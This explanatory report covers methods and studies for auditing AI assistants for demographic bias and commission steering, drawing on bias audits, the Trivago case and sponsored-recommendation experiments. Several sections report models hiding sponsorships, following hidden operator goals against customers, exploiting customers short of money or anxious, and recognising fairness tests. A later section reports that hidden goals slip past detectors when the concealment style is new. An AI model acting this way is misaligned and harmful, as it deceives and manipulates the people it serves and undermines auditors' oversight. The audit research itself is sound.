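How an auditor tells the product which demographic group the user belongs to can reverse the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice: giving the model a first name, stating the user's race and sex, rewriting the question in African American English, and putting an earlier conversation with someone from that group before the question.

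They then measured how much each cue shifted the model's answers from those it gave without a cue. The kind of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. The same kind of cue produced almost identical shifts for Black and White users, with a correlation of 0.98 across questions. Different kinds of cue for the same group produced shifts with an average correlation of only 0.66.

Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. They also counted how often a single cue pointed in the opposite direction from most of the others, which happened in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but an auditor who used only one cue would not have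 known that others gave different results.

One reason is that models often don't register the identity the auditor has in mind. The researchers asked two of the models below, along with a third, to guess the race of users whom the cue presented as Black:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B guessed Black | GPT-5.2 guessed Black | What else the cue changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | Little, but it draws attention to race |
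| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | Grammar, formality and apparent region |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | Apparent class and age |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | Topic and length |

If an auditor varies names and finds no gap, the product may treat groups alike, or it may not have connected the names with race, in which case it could still discriminate against users who mention their race. When researchers signalled a user's race, the race the model inferred generally predicted its answers better than the race they had signalled. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by $1,239 between users it inferred to be Black and those it inferred to be White, but by an insignificant $238 between users whose cues signalled those races.

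A further objection to using names is that they also suggest social class. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) ranks 76 first names by how often employers contacted invented applicants who had them. The ranking largely followed race and sex, but the paper notes that employers could have been reacting to other features of the names that are correlated with race and sex. Hispanic names can also suggest that someone was born abroad, and *AgentFairBench* warns that they do not isolate race.

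An auditor can reduce this problem by using many names per group and choosing names that people associate with similar levels of education. Using only one or two names is risky, as the "Greg Baker" result in Young and Matthews's audit showed. If class explains a gap between Black and White names, applicants with Black names are still worse off, but the case looks more like disparate impact than disparate treatment.

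Stating race avoids the ambiguity of names, but it may make the model answer more carefully than usual. The six differences that Young and Matthews found with the Holm correction all appeared when the description stated the patient's race, and all favoured Black patients. The same shift was weaker when only the name conveyed race. Young and Matthews suggest that developers have trained models to take care when someone mentions a protected characteristic, though they didn't test this.

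Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, and asked what the request was for, 89 percent of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. To disguise the test, they mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list. Only 2 percent of answers then mentioned fairness or bias. But the figure was also 89 percent when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the identical text, rather than the names, may have revealed the test.

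### Dialect and the quality of service

Dialect changes the wording of a request, so it can cause bad answers even if the product never infers anything about the user. OLMo 2, the third model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, never identified a user as Black from African American English, but its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models.

The auditor has to make sure that the two versions of a question differ only in dialect. Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of tweets in African American and standard English, and found that the models associated the African American versions with lower-status jobs and criminality. Harvey and colleagues criticise this study. The dataset's creators had paid people online to translate the tweets into standard English, and the translators often made them more formal. More than 10 percent of the originals also contained more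 swear words than their translations. Some of the measured difference may therefore have come from formality or swearing.

Harvey and her co-authors propose a method in which the auditor chooses a product, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, sends them to the product, and compares the quality of the answers. Ideally, speakers of each dialect would write the questions. If this is too expensive, the auditor can use Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists. Harvey and her co-authors advise against having a language model do the rewriting, because language models exaggerate dialects.

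Researchers auditing Amazon's Rufus chatbot rewrote questions in five dialects and kept a standard American version. They made three less formal variants of each version by first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors, which produced 720 prompts in total. They recorded whether Rufus gave a wrong answer or said it was unsure.

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. Much of the problem came from questions that leave out the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do, such as "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a specific product omitted the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly in 25 of 36 cases (69 percent), usually by searching for other products, compared with 6 of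 108 cases (6 percent) when the verb was present. Amazon could use that result to fix the fault, which its engineers could not have located from the overall gap between dialects alone.

The researchers claim only to have found evidence of bias against text in a dialect, because a program wrote the questions and real speakers might write to Rufus differently. The program also changes the standard questions more for some dialects than for others. Many of its Chicano English questions were identical to the standard ones, so the audit provides little evidence of how Rufus responds to Chicano English as people write it.

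### The form of the question

Many audits ask for one-word answers because they are easy to count. Gao and colleagues told the models to reply only "yes" or "no", and suppressed the written reasoning of models that normally reason before they answer. A recruiter might instead ask an assistant to summarise a candidate's strengths, and bias could appear in the wording of the summary without changing any yes-or-no decision.

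Sometimes a yes-or-no answer doesn't fit the task. The clinician who reviewed the triage cases for *AgentFairBench* objected that triage decides who gets treated first and does not turn patients away. *AgentFairBench* therefore treats its triage results as weaker than those for hiring and lending.

A badly designed question can also hide a bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Depending on the model, between 61 and 100 percent of answers repeated that rating. An audit based on those cases would have found equal ratings for every group because the models weren't assessing the pain. The researchers removed the patients' ratings before the main study.

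An audit's results might also depend on whether it asks for ratings or rankings. Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tested how models allocate charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage by having models score single applications from 1 to 5 and rank others in groups of four.

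Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal that Lukk reported. In their main test, on Black applicants in hiring, the difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's. When they ran Lukk's original aid requests, both effects pointed in the same direction as before, though neither was significant. The reversal may therefore be specific to charitable aid. It may also depend on forcing the model to rank equal applications, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

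The order of the applications did affect the rankings. The first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The data can't establish that position matters more than demographic group, but the auditor needs to randomise the order, as with the kettles.

### When nobody knows who the users are

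Suppliers often don't know the race or sex of their real users. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that indirect discrimination can then stay hidden from the organisation as well as the victim. A bank whose software rejects too many women's loan applications won't notice unless it compares the rejection rates for women and men.

Such data may become scarcer in the United States. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026), the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, proposed ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. These reports cover employees, not rejected applicants, but they are among the few standard sources for comparing one employer's workforce with others.

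A supplier can ask users to volunteer their traits, although those who answer may not be typical of all users. It can also infer traits from names or addresses, but mistakes usually make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the inference is wrong for 20 percent of each, regardless of their outcomes. Each inferred group then contains 20 percent of people from the other group, so a true gap of ten percentage points appears as six.

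### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

People would disagree about what counts as a fair result even if the data were perfect. Some consider a product fair if it treats people alike regardless of race or sex. Others think it must also avoid unjustified differences in results between groups.

Gao and colleagues apply the equal-treatment standard, which they say a screener fails by favouring either group. They therefore object to the newer models' preference for Black-sounding names as well as the older preference for White-sounding ones. Someone concerned with outcomes might reply that a small preference for Black applicants offsets the disadvantage they face elsewhere. But an applicant who loses an interview because of that preference may not have benefited from other employers' discrimination.

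Comparing outcomes involves a further choice, because there are several outcomes to equalise. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 500 in group A and 250 in group B are qualified. A screener finds 80 percent of the qualified people in each group, and 80 percent of those it selects are qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 of 500 | 200 of 250 |
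| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 750 (6.7%) |
| All applicants selected | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

The screener is equally accurate for both groups on the two measures that an employer would probably choose. But an unqualified applicant is three times as likely to be selected in group A as in group B, and the ratio of selection rates is 0.5, well below four-fifths. To reach four-fifths without selecting fewer people from group A, the employer would have to select 400 people from group B, of whom at least 150 would be unqualified. When the share of qualified people differs between groups, a screener that selects both qualified and unqualified people cannot equalise all three of the share of qualified people it selects, the share of unqualified people it selects and the share of its selections who are qualified.

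The calculation also assumes that someone has fairly judged who is qualified. In the 1980s, a British medical school trained a program on its staff's past admissions decisions. The staff had discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, and the program did the same. It would have looked accurate when measured against those past decisions.

US law does not require equal outcomes, even under the doctrine of disparate impact, because an employer can justify a test by showing that it is relevant to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that this makes the doctrine well suited to AI. She says the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An applicant can raise that question even when the employer has no idea why the software rejected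 them and proving intent would be nearly impossible.

The Trump administration rejects this approach. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. According to *DOJ*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the office reasoned that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but has never guaranteed equal outcomes. The department worries that employers who are liable for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid them. It believes unequal results should matter only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

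The change has gone beyond hiring. The FTC gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*), leaving consumers with less federal protection. By October the EEOC had submitted its plan to rescind its hiring guidelines for White House review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). But the Justice Department's opinion does not change the underlying statute, and private and state-law claims remain possible (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

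Matched tests would remain useful even if disparate impact disappeared from federal law, because they test for equal treatment: whether a product gives a different answer when only the identity cue changes. In Europe, comparisons of outcomes also keep their legal role. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that a practice can be indirect discrimination without any intent to discriminate, unless the organisation has an objective justification, meaning that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

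### When a difference is justified personalisation

An assistant should sometimes give two people different answers, such as when a man and a woman ask which cancer screenings they need. Tonneau and colleagues avoided such cases by asking only questions whose answers should not depend on race or sex. For instance, they specified the job, location, education and experience in their salary questions, so they counted any remaining difference between groups as bias.

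Most chatbot requests are less clear-cut. Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, and the model that read the conversations rated this as a harmful stereotype more often than it did most other racial differences. They note that if people in a group tend to prefer certain answers, adapting to the group could make the average user happier. But they also note that a name does not reliably reveal anyone's race or sex, and people get worse advice when the assistant guesses wrong about them.

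Relevance and the harm a mistake could do help to separate these cases. A user who mentions being pregnant when asking about a medicine has supplied a fact that changes the correct answer. A first name does not change what a software engineer's work is worth, and a woman advised to ask for less because of her name may lose thousands of dollars. A poor restaurant suggestion does little harm, but the assistant could avoid guessing by asking what food the user likes. Because that alternative is available, a supplier would also find it harder to argue under European law that guessing from names is proportionate.

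Income is not usually a protected characteristic, so an assistant that varies its sponsored recommendations with a user's apparent wealth may be exploiting that user without discriminating in the legal sense.

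## Testing for recommendations that serve the supplier

An AI product can treat all its customers alike and still give them all advice that suits the supplier. A recommendation is self-serving if the supplier's interest has shifted it from what the product would otherwise recommend. To measure the shift, an auditor has to estimate what the product would recommend if the supplier had nothing to gain.

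Suppose a booking assistant recommends a certain hotel to 60 percent of travellers, and the hotel pays commission. The hotel may be the best in town, so that figure alone doesn't show steering. If the assistant would have recommended it to 55 percent of travellers without the commission, the self-serving part is five percentage points.

### Four baselines

An auditor can estimate the missing figure in four ways:

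| Baseline | What the auditor needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the commercial instruction | Control over the instructions | It misses preferences that the model learned in training |
| Randomly assigned sponsorship | The power to choose the sponsors | Real sponsors may differ from random ones |
| An independent quality ranking | An agreed measure of quality | It ignores whatever the ranking leaves out |
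| The user's stated preferences | Customers whose wishes are known | Customers may not mention everything they care about |

The most direct method is to compare the model's answers with and without the instruction. But a developer that also sells products may have trained its model to favour them, in which case the answers would be the same.

An audit can avoid arguments about whether sponsored products are better by randomly choosing which products are sponsored. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated one in five books in a large catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose an e-book from it. The sponsored books were no better than the rest on average, so people who got neutral advice would choose one about 20 percent of the time.

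An independent ranking works best when the options differ in only one way that matters. For example, if two booking sites offer the same room on the same terms, the cheaper offer is better. Two different hotels are harder to rank because they usually differ in several ways that matter.

An assistant can influence which preferences a customer states, which makes stated preferences a less reliable standard for judging its recommendations, even though they seem the fairest one. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated shoppers. Headphones A score 9 out of 10 on one feature, say sound quality, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life. Headphones B score 4, 10 and 6, and cost slightly more. One shopper gives sound 68 percent of the weight in his decision, comfort 22 percent and battery life 10 percent. The assistant asks him only whether comfort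 or battery life matters more. He truthfully says comfort, and the assistant recommends B. By his own weights, A is worth 0.760 to him and B only 0.525. A second shopper, who gives comfort 68 percent and sound 22 percent, would answer the same way, and B is the right choice for her. An auditor who read both conversations could not tell which shopper had received bad advice.

Li then ran 40 cases in which one model asked the question and another, which didn't know who the sponsor was, made the recommendation. With neutral questions, the second model chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. The figure stayed at 40 percent when Li told the first model that the platform would benefit from one product but asked the model to remain helpful. It rose to 70 percent when Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and leave out its rival's. An LLM judge checked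 20 of these last cases and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. An auditor who examined only the final recommendations would therefore miss slanted questions, though the experiment doesn't show that any real assistant asks them.

### Advertising, fame, flattery and merit

Four other things can look like self-serving advice, and the first is labelled advertising. Users can tell whose interest a labelled advertisement below a chatbot's answer serves, and it doesn't make the advice self-serving as long as the answer stays the same. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it generates ChatGPT's answers independently of the advertisements. An auditor could check this by asking the same questions before and after a brand starts to advertise, and comparing any change with the change for a similar brand that doesn't advertise.

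A shifted recommendation can still do harm when it is labelled. In the e-book experiment, people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8 percent, and when Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade people, it rose to 61.2 percent. When they also warned people and labelled the books "Sponsored", the figure was 55.5 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without a label, 22 percent of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing bias. The participants were real people who would receive the book they chose, so the experiment is better evidence about customers than a simulation. But choosing a free e-book is a minor decision, and the models had been explicitly told to persuade.

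A brand's fame can also confuse the results of these tests. Chu and Hou gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One product had a real brand name and nine had invented ones. In 670 trials the models recommended the real brand every time, without being told to favour it. But when an invented brand had the better specifications in a two-product comparison, the models chose the real brand only 1.7 to 4.6 percent of the time, depending on the type of product. The researchers estimate that with a rating advantage of 0.075 stars, an unknown brand would win half the time.

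An AI product may favor a retailer's own brand because the brand is well known, even if the retailer did nothing to create that preference. An auditor can distinguish this from steering by giving the products invented names, or by comparing the brand's results with and without the commercial instruction.

DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, includes a test of whether models favour their own developer's products. Comparing the developer's model with rival companies' models can help distinguish favouritism from the product's fame, because every company's model should tend to recommend a famous product. Suppose rival companies' models recommend a certain chatbot in 30 percent of comparisons, but its own developer's model does so in 50 percent. Fame can't easily explain the extra 20 points, though the models may have learned from different data.

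A flattering assistant agrees with whatever the customer already seems to want. The auditor can detect this by having one simulated customer say she likes the sponsored product and another say she likes its rival. A flattering assistant would favor whichever product the customer says she likes, while a commercially biased one would favor the sponsored product in both conversations. An assistant can also flatter customers as a sales technique, so finding flattery doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

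Lastly, the supplier's product may be the best one. An audit needs to include such cases, because an assistant that never recommended its supplier's products would also give some customers bad advice. In Li's experiment, the sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of the 40 cases. The recommending model chose it in all 16, even after slanted questions, so all the harm came from the other 24.

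### The case against Trivago

Regulators dealt with self-serving recommendations before chatbots existed. The hotel comparison website Trivago ran television advertisements in Australia promising to help people find "the ideal hotel for the best price". The Federal Court of Australia's ruling on liability, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), explains how the site chose what to show. For each hotel, Trivago collected offers from several booking sites and displayed one of them in large green type. A booking site paid Trivago a fee whenever someone clicked on its offer, even if they never booked a room. Each booking site decided how much to bid per click, and Trivago hid offers whose bids were below its minimum.

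Trivago's algorithm scored each offer on its price, the fee paid to Trivago and several other inputs, and showed the highest-scoring offer in green. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago in August 2018. Each side hired a computer scientist, and the two studied the algorithm and data from four cities on three dates. They agreed that in 66.8 percent of listings, Trivago had put an offer in green when a cheaper one was available.

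The experts disagreed about how much the fees mattered. The regulator's expert trained a model to predict which offer would appear in green. The fee accounted for 53 to 59 percent of the predictive importance, and the price for no more than 1 percent. Trivago's expert changed the inputs to the company's formula and measured the effect. By his method, price accounted for 46 to 60 percent of the importance and the fee for 34 to 45 percent.

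He explained the difference by comparing the offers to apartments in his neighbourhood, which all cost about the same because nobody would visit one that cost much more. In a model predicting which apartments people rented, sunlight might matter and price might not, even though renters' concern about price was what kept the rents similar. In the same way, he argued, the fee only broke ties between offers at similar prices. The judge pointed out that a significant portion of the offers were not similarly priced.

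Both experts accepted that each method was valid for its own question. The first method explains which offers won among those that booking sites actually made, and the second shows what would happen if a price or fee changed. An auditor should decide which question to answer before choosing a method. The choice did not change the outcome for Trivago, because even its own expert's method gave the fee at least a third of the importance.

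HWL Ebsworth's *Major ACCC win Federal Court rules Trivago mislead customers*, a law firm's summary, quotes the judge's finding that Trivago's algorithm "did not use non-price attributes of the offers". Trivago therefore could not have justified its choice of green offers by pointing to other benefits, such as breakfast, even if some of those offers happened to include them.

Trivago lost at trial in January 2020 and lost its appeal, *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), that November, as the regulator announced in *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*. The Federal Court of Australia's ruling on penalties, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), quantified the harm. Between December 2016 and September 2019, people clicked on green offers about 104 million times, and in about 57 million of those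 cases the offer was not the cheapest. The two sides estimated that people who booked after clicking on a more expensive offer paid about A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost, or A$30 million after cancellations. Trivago collected between A$53 million and A$58 million more in fees than it would have if those people had clicked on the cheapest offer.

For the booking sites that shared data, about 3 percent of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held for the more expensive green offers, the average customer overpaid by just over A$20, and few would have noticed.

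The court ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million. The regulator had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. Trivago was penalised for misleading people about its prices, so a site that openly ranked hotels by the fees they paid would have been a different case.

### Amazon's search rankings

The experts in the Trivago case could study the company's algorithm, but outside researchers usually have only the results. The Markup, an American news organisation, collected product listings from Amazon, trained a model to predict how the site ranked them, and examined which features the model relied on.

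*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated The Markup's analysis and found that the result depended on the choice of model. In The Markup's model, the most important feature was whether the product belonged to an Amazon brand, followed by its reviews. Another model of the same type, with different settings, was equally accurate but ranked the features differently. Amazon could therefore have disputed the audit by producing a model that made its brand look less important.

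Rawal and colleagues propose a method that directly estimates how much each feature helps to predict the rankings. Like the earlier analysis, theirs found that being an Amazon brand was the most important feature. They also found that products sold by Amazon tended to rank higher, which the earlier analysis had missed. But a feature can predict a ranking without causing it. If Amazon's own products also arrived sooner, and the algorithm favored fast delivery, they would rank higher even if the algorithm ignored the brand. With a chatbot, an auditor can often determine whether the brand itself affects a recommendation by changing only the brand name.

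### Seven conflicts of interest

Wu and colleagues identified seven situations in which a supplier's interest conflicts with a customer's. In their flight-booking experiment, which used 23 models, they chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so no airline's reputation could explain the results. The later tests covered fewer models than the first.

| Situation | What the models did |
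|---|---|
| The sponsored flight costs nearly twice as much | 18 of 23 models recommended it more than half the time |
| The customer asks to book with an airline that isn't a sponsor | Every model sometimes suggested the sponsored flight instead, GPT-5.1 in 81 to 94 percent of replies |
| The assistant describes both flights | When it mentioned the sponsored flight, Grok 4.1 Fast praised it more in 93 to 97 percent of replies, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 0 to 4 percent |
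| The customer may want to know about the sponsorship | On average, 65 percent of replies that mentioned the sponsored flight hid the sponsorship |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | On average, 21 percent of those replies left out the price |
| The customer asks a maths question that the model can answer | Every model answered it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a sponsored study service in 47 percent of replies |
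| The sponsor is a payday lender and the customer is in financial trouble | Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lender at least 60 percent of the time |

A model could do well in one situation and badly in another. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lender or gave the sponsored flight extra praise, but it hid the sponsorship in at least 95 percent of the replies that mentioned that flight. GPT-5.1 never promoted the study service but recommended the lender.

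The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 percent of customers who seemed rich and 48.6 percent of those who seemed poor. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by 17.5 points for rich customers and fell by 9 points for poor ones, though the fall could be due to chance. In the second test, some models treated poor customers worse. For example, Llama 4 Maverick with reasoning mentioned the sponsored flight, which customers had not asked for, to 53 percent of poor customers and 31 percent of rich ones.

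To find out what the models were weighing, the researchers varied the commission rate and the customer's wealth. They fitted this equation to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of recommending the sponsored flight:

log-odds = α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. A high α means the model favours the sponsored flight whatever the extra cost to the customer or the commission to the company. A positive β means it does so less when the extra cost is large for that customer, and a positive γ means it does so more when the commission is larger. Most models had a high α and responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission rate was inconsistent. This suggests that they were mostly following the instruction to favour certain airlines and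 did little to calculate what the company would earn. However, the researchers note that a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time can hardly recommend it more often when the commission is higher.

When told to put customers first, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 percent of the time. An operator that adds such an instruction therefore needs to test whether it works.

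The overall pattern is more reliable than the figures for individual models, because the paper gives conflicting figures for some of them. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of recommending the sponsored flight to poor customers is 27 percent in the introduction and 0 percent in the results. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves, so the results don't show how many operators encourage their assistants to favour sponsors.

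### A replication and a remedy

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. In their version the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53 percent. Individual rates ranged from 17 percent for Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. Both OpenAI models promoted the payday lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000.

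The replication nearly failed because of two technical errors. At first the researchers' LLM judge could write only 64 tokens, or word fragments, and it used them all on hidden reasoning before giving a label. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, although the original results had led the researchers to expect about 65 percent for one model. The judge also received the models' private reasoning along with their answers, and it counted the word "sponsoring" in that reasoning as disclosure to customers. The rate of hidden sponsorship therefore appeared to be 3 percent. Uncorrected, the first error would have greatly understated how often the models recommended sponsored products, and the second how often they hid the sponsorship.

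Maier and colleagues also looked for ways customers could protect themselves. The most effective was to ask the assistant for a neutral comparison table first, which cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 percent for the ten models and from 53 percent to zero for the OpenAI models.

This is a large effect for a request of about 30 tokens, but the assistant in the experiment had just two flights to compare. A real booking site might give its assistant only the flights that pay commission, and a table of those would not help much. Customers also have to suspect a problem before they think to ask. The researchers say comparing prices doesn't solve the payday loan problem either, because a person in financial trouble may need advice not to borrow at all.

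### Measuring commission steering

Liu's TourMart aims to give a company a single figure for how much its booking assistant steers customers. As in the trials described earlier, a simulated traveller considers the same package after a sales message and after a plain description. A language model reads the message and rates how well the package seems to fit, how trustworthy and risky it seems, and how urgent the decision feels. A fixed rule adds the effect of these ratings to the package's value minus its price, and the traveller accepts if the total is high enough.

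In the rule, λ determines how strongly the impressions count, and κ limits their effect to a share of the traveller's budget. With κ at 0.05 and a budget of $2,000, the message can change the package's perceived value by at most $100. Liu tested 36 combinations of λ and κ. The 7.69-point gap reported earlier came from setting λ to 1 and κ to 0.05, and the largest gap was 10.49 points.

TourMart also checks the sales messages for faults that could distort the result. One model hedged or refused in 55.9 percent of its messages, and another included internal product codes in more than 80 percent.

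Liu suggests that a company could report the main result as "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That would overstate the result. The figure is a net 11 acceptances out of 143 cases that Liu selected because the traveller could easily have decided either way. If only one traveller in ten were that undecided, and the message had no effect on the rest, the figure would be about 0.8 per 100. The main settings, which Liu calls "deployed", are simulation values that don't come from any real booking site.

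The comparison also can't separate the effect of motive from that of style, because the sales message differs from the plain description in both. An enthusiastic message from an assistant with no commission to earn might persuade just as many travellers. To isolate the effect of the commission, a company could have its assistant write sales messages with and without knowledge of the commission rates.

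### Hidden goals and vulnerable customers

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, collecting 619,600 replies from 15 models acting as company chat assistants. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to accept a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund from an airline. They first asked each model 20 times which option it preferred, and kept the decision only if at least 80 percent of the clear answers agreed. They then told the model, in instructions hidden from the customer, to get the customer to choose the other option.

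Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden goal. The nine models with downloadable weights pushed the second option in 13.9 percent of replies without the goal, 54.1 percent with it, and 69.3 percent when the instructions also offered points for success. The three Gemini models followed the plain instruction in 86.5 to 91.4 percent of replies. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, did not exceed 2.1 percent under any version of the instructions.

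Jiang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models took advantage of vulnerable customers. In some messages the customer disclosed a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now". A matched message said the opposite: "Money is not an issue for me right now". A model can use either statement to sell something. It might tell a poor customer that the voucher will ease the strain, or tell a rich one that she can easily afford an upgrade. To show that the model targets vulnerability, the goal must increase such tactics more for the vulnerable customer than for the other one. The researchers measured this with a difference-in-differences:

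τ = (vulnerable, with goal − vulnerable, without goal) − (control, with goal − control, without goal)

Each term is the share of replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to choose the goal option. If the goal raises that share from 2 to 20 percent for customers who are short of money and from 1 to 9 percent for those who aren't, the increases are 18 and 8 percentage points, so τ is 10 points. Subtracting the rates without a goal removes any tendency to do this that was already present, and subtracting the control group's increase removes the effect of having any personal detail to exploit.

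In the nine downloadable models, τ was 10.4 points for customers who were short of money and 6.7 points for those who said they were anxious. It was −3.4 points for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, so the models exploited them slightly less than knowledgeable customers. Twelve of the 15 models targeted either anxious customers or those short of money. GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse for customers who were short of money, with a τ of −6.7 points, and advised one of them not to buy the seat selection it had been told to sell.

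Some replies could have done serious harm. One assistant was told in its instructions that management and the legal team had approved the goal, and it repeated this to a customer while talking them out of getting a second opinion before spinal surgery.

The researchers used synthetic customers, who each wrote one message and had only two options. The hidden goal always favored the option the model had first rejected. In practice, a company's goal will sometimes match the best advice, so the share of harmful replies would probably be lower in real use. The experiment shows that most of these models will act against a customer when an operator tells them to, but GPT-6.1-sol nearly always refuses.

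### Detecting steering from the conversation

A regulator that receives a customer's complaint may have only the conversation as evidence. Jiang and colleagues trained small language models to tell ordinary sales talk from replies that exploited the customer's situation. The better model was right 79 percent of the time when it saw only the reply, and 83 percent when it also saw the customer's message. LLM judges not trained for this task averaged at most 62 percent.

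Half of the replies in this test were exploitative, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. Exploitation is probably rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the detector's warnings would be false alarms. The detector also missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because sympathetic and manipulative replies use similar words. It did even worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from its training.

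Finding out whether an operator had set a goal was harder. The researchers scored detectors by how often they ranked a random reply written under a goal above a random reply written without one, so guessing would score 50 percent. When the instructions stated the goal openly, the detectors scored about 94 percent. When the instructions also told the assistant to hide the goal, the score fell to 61 percent for the downloadable models and 53 percent for the commercial ones. Two people who tried to identify 50 such replies were right 56 and 66 percent of the time.

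Training the detector on examples of hidden goals raised its score for the commercial models to 84 percent. But the detector lost much of its accuracy on styles of concealment it had not seen, so an operator could make detection less reliable by hiding its goal in a new way. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their assistants' commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

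### Where the push came from

The product descriptions an assistant reads can strongly affect what it recommends, as can the operator's instructions and the model's training. When Chu and Hou added an invented clinical trial to an unknown skincare brand's description, the models recommended that brand over the famous one 73 percent of the time, up from about 4 percent. Neither the operator nor the developer had told the models to prefer the unknown brand. A retailer that writes such descriptions for its own brand is still responsible for the result.

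With the supplier's cooperation, an auditor can remove the possible causes one at a time. Suppose a shopping assistant has three equally good kettles to choose from, and one is the retailer's own brand:

| Version of the assistant | Recommends the own-brand kettle |
|---|---|
| As customers use it | 70% |
| Without the commercial instruction | 55% |
| Also with the same description for every kettle | 45% |
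| Also with invented brand names | 33% |

In this example, the instruction accounts for 15 points, the descriptions for 10 and the brand name for 12, and the final figure is what chance would produce. If the causes reinforce one another, these amounts depend on the order in which the auditor removes them. The auditor can check for this by testing every combination, which takes eight versions instead of four.

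An outside auditor can't remove the operator's instruction from a shopping assistant, but can give the underlying model the same questions and product descriptions through its API. If the assistant favours the operator's own-brand kettle and the underlying model does not, something the operator added is probably responsible, though it could be a search tool or a filter rather than a commercial instruction. The comparison works only if the auditor knows which model the operator uses.

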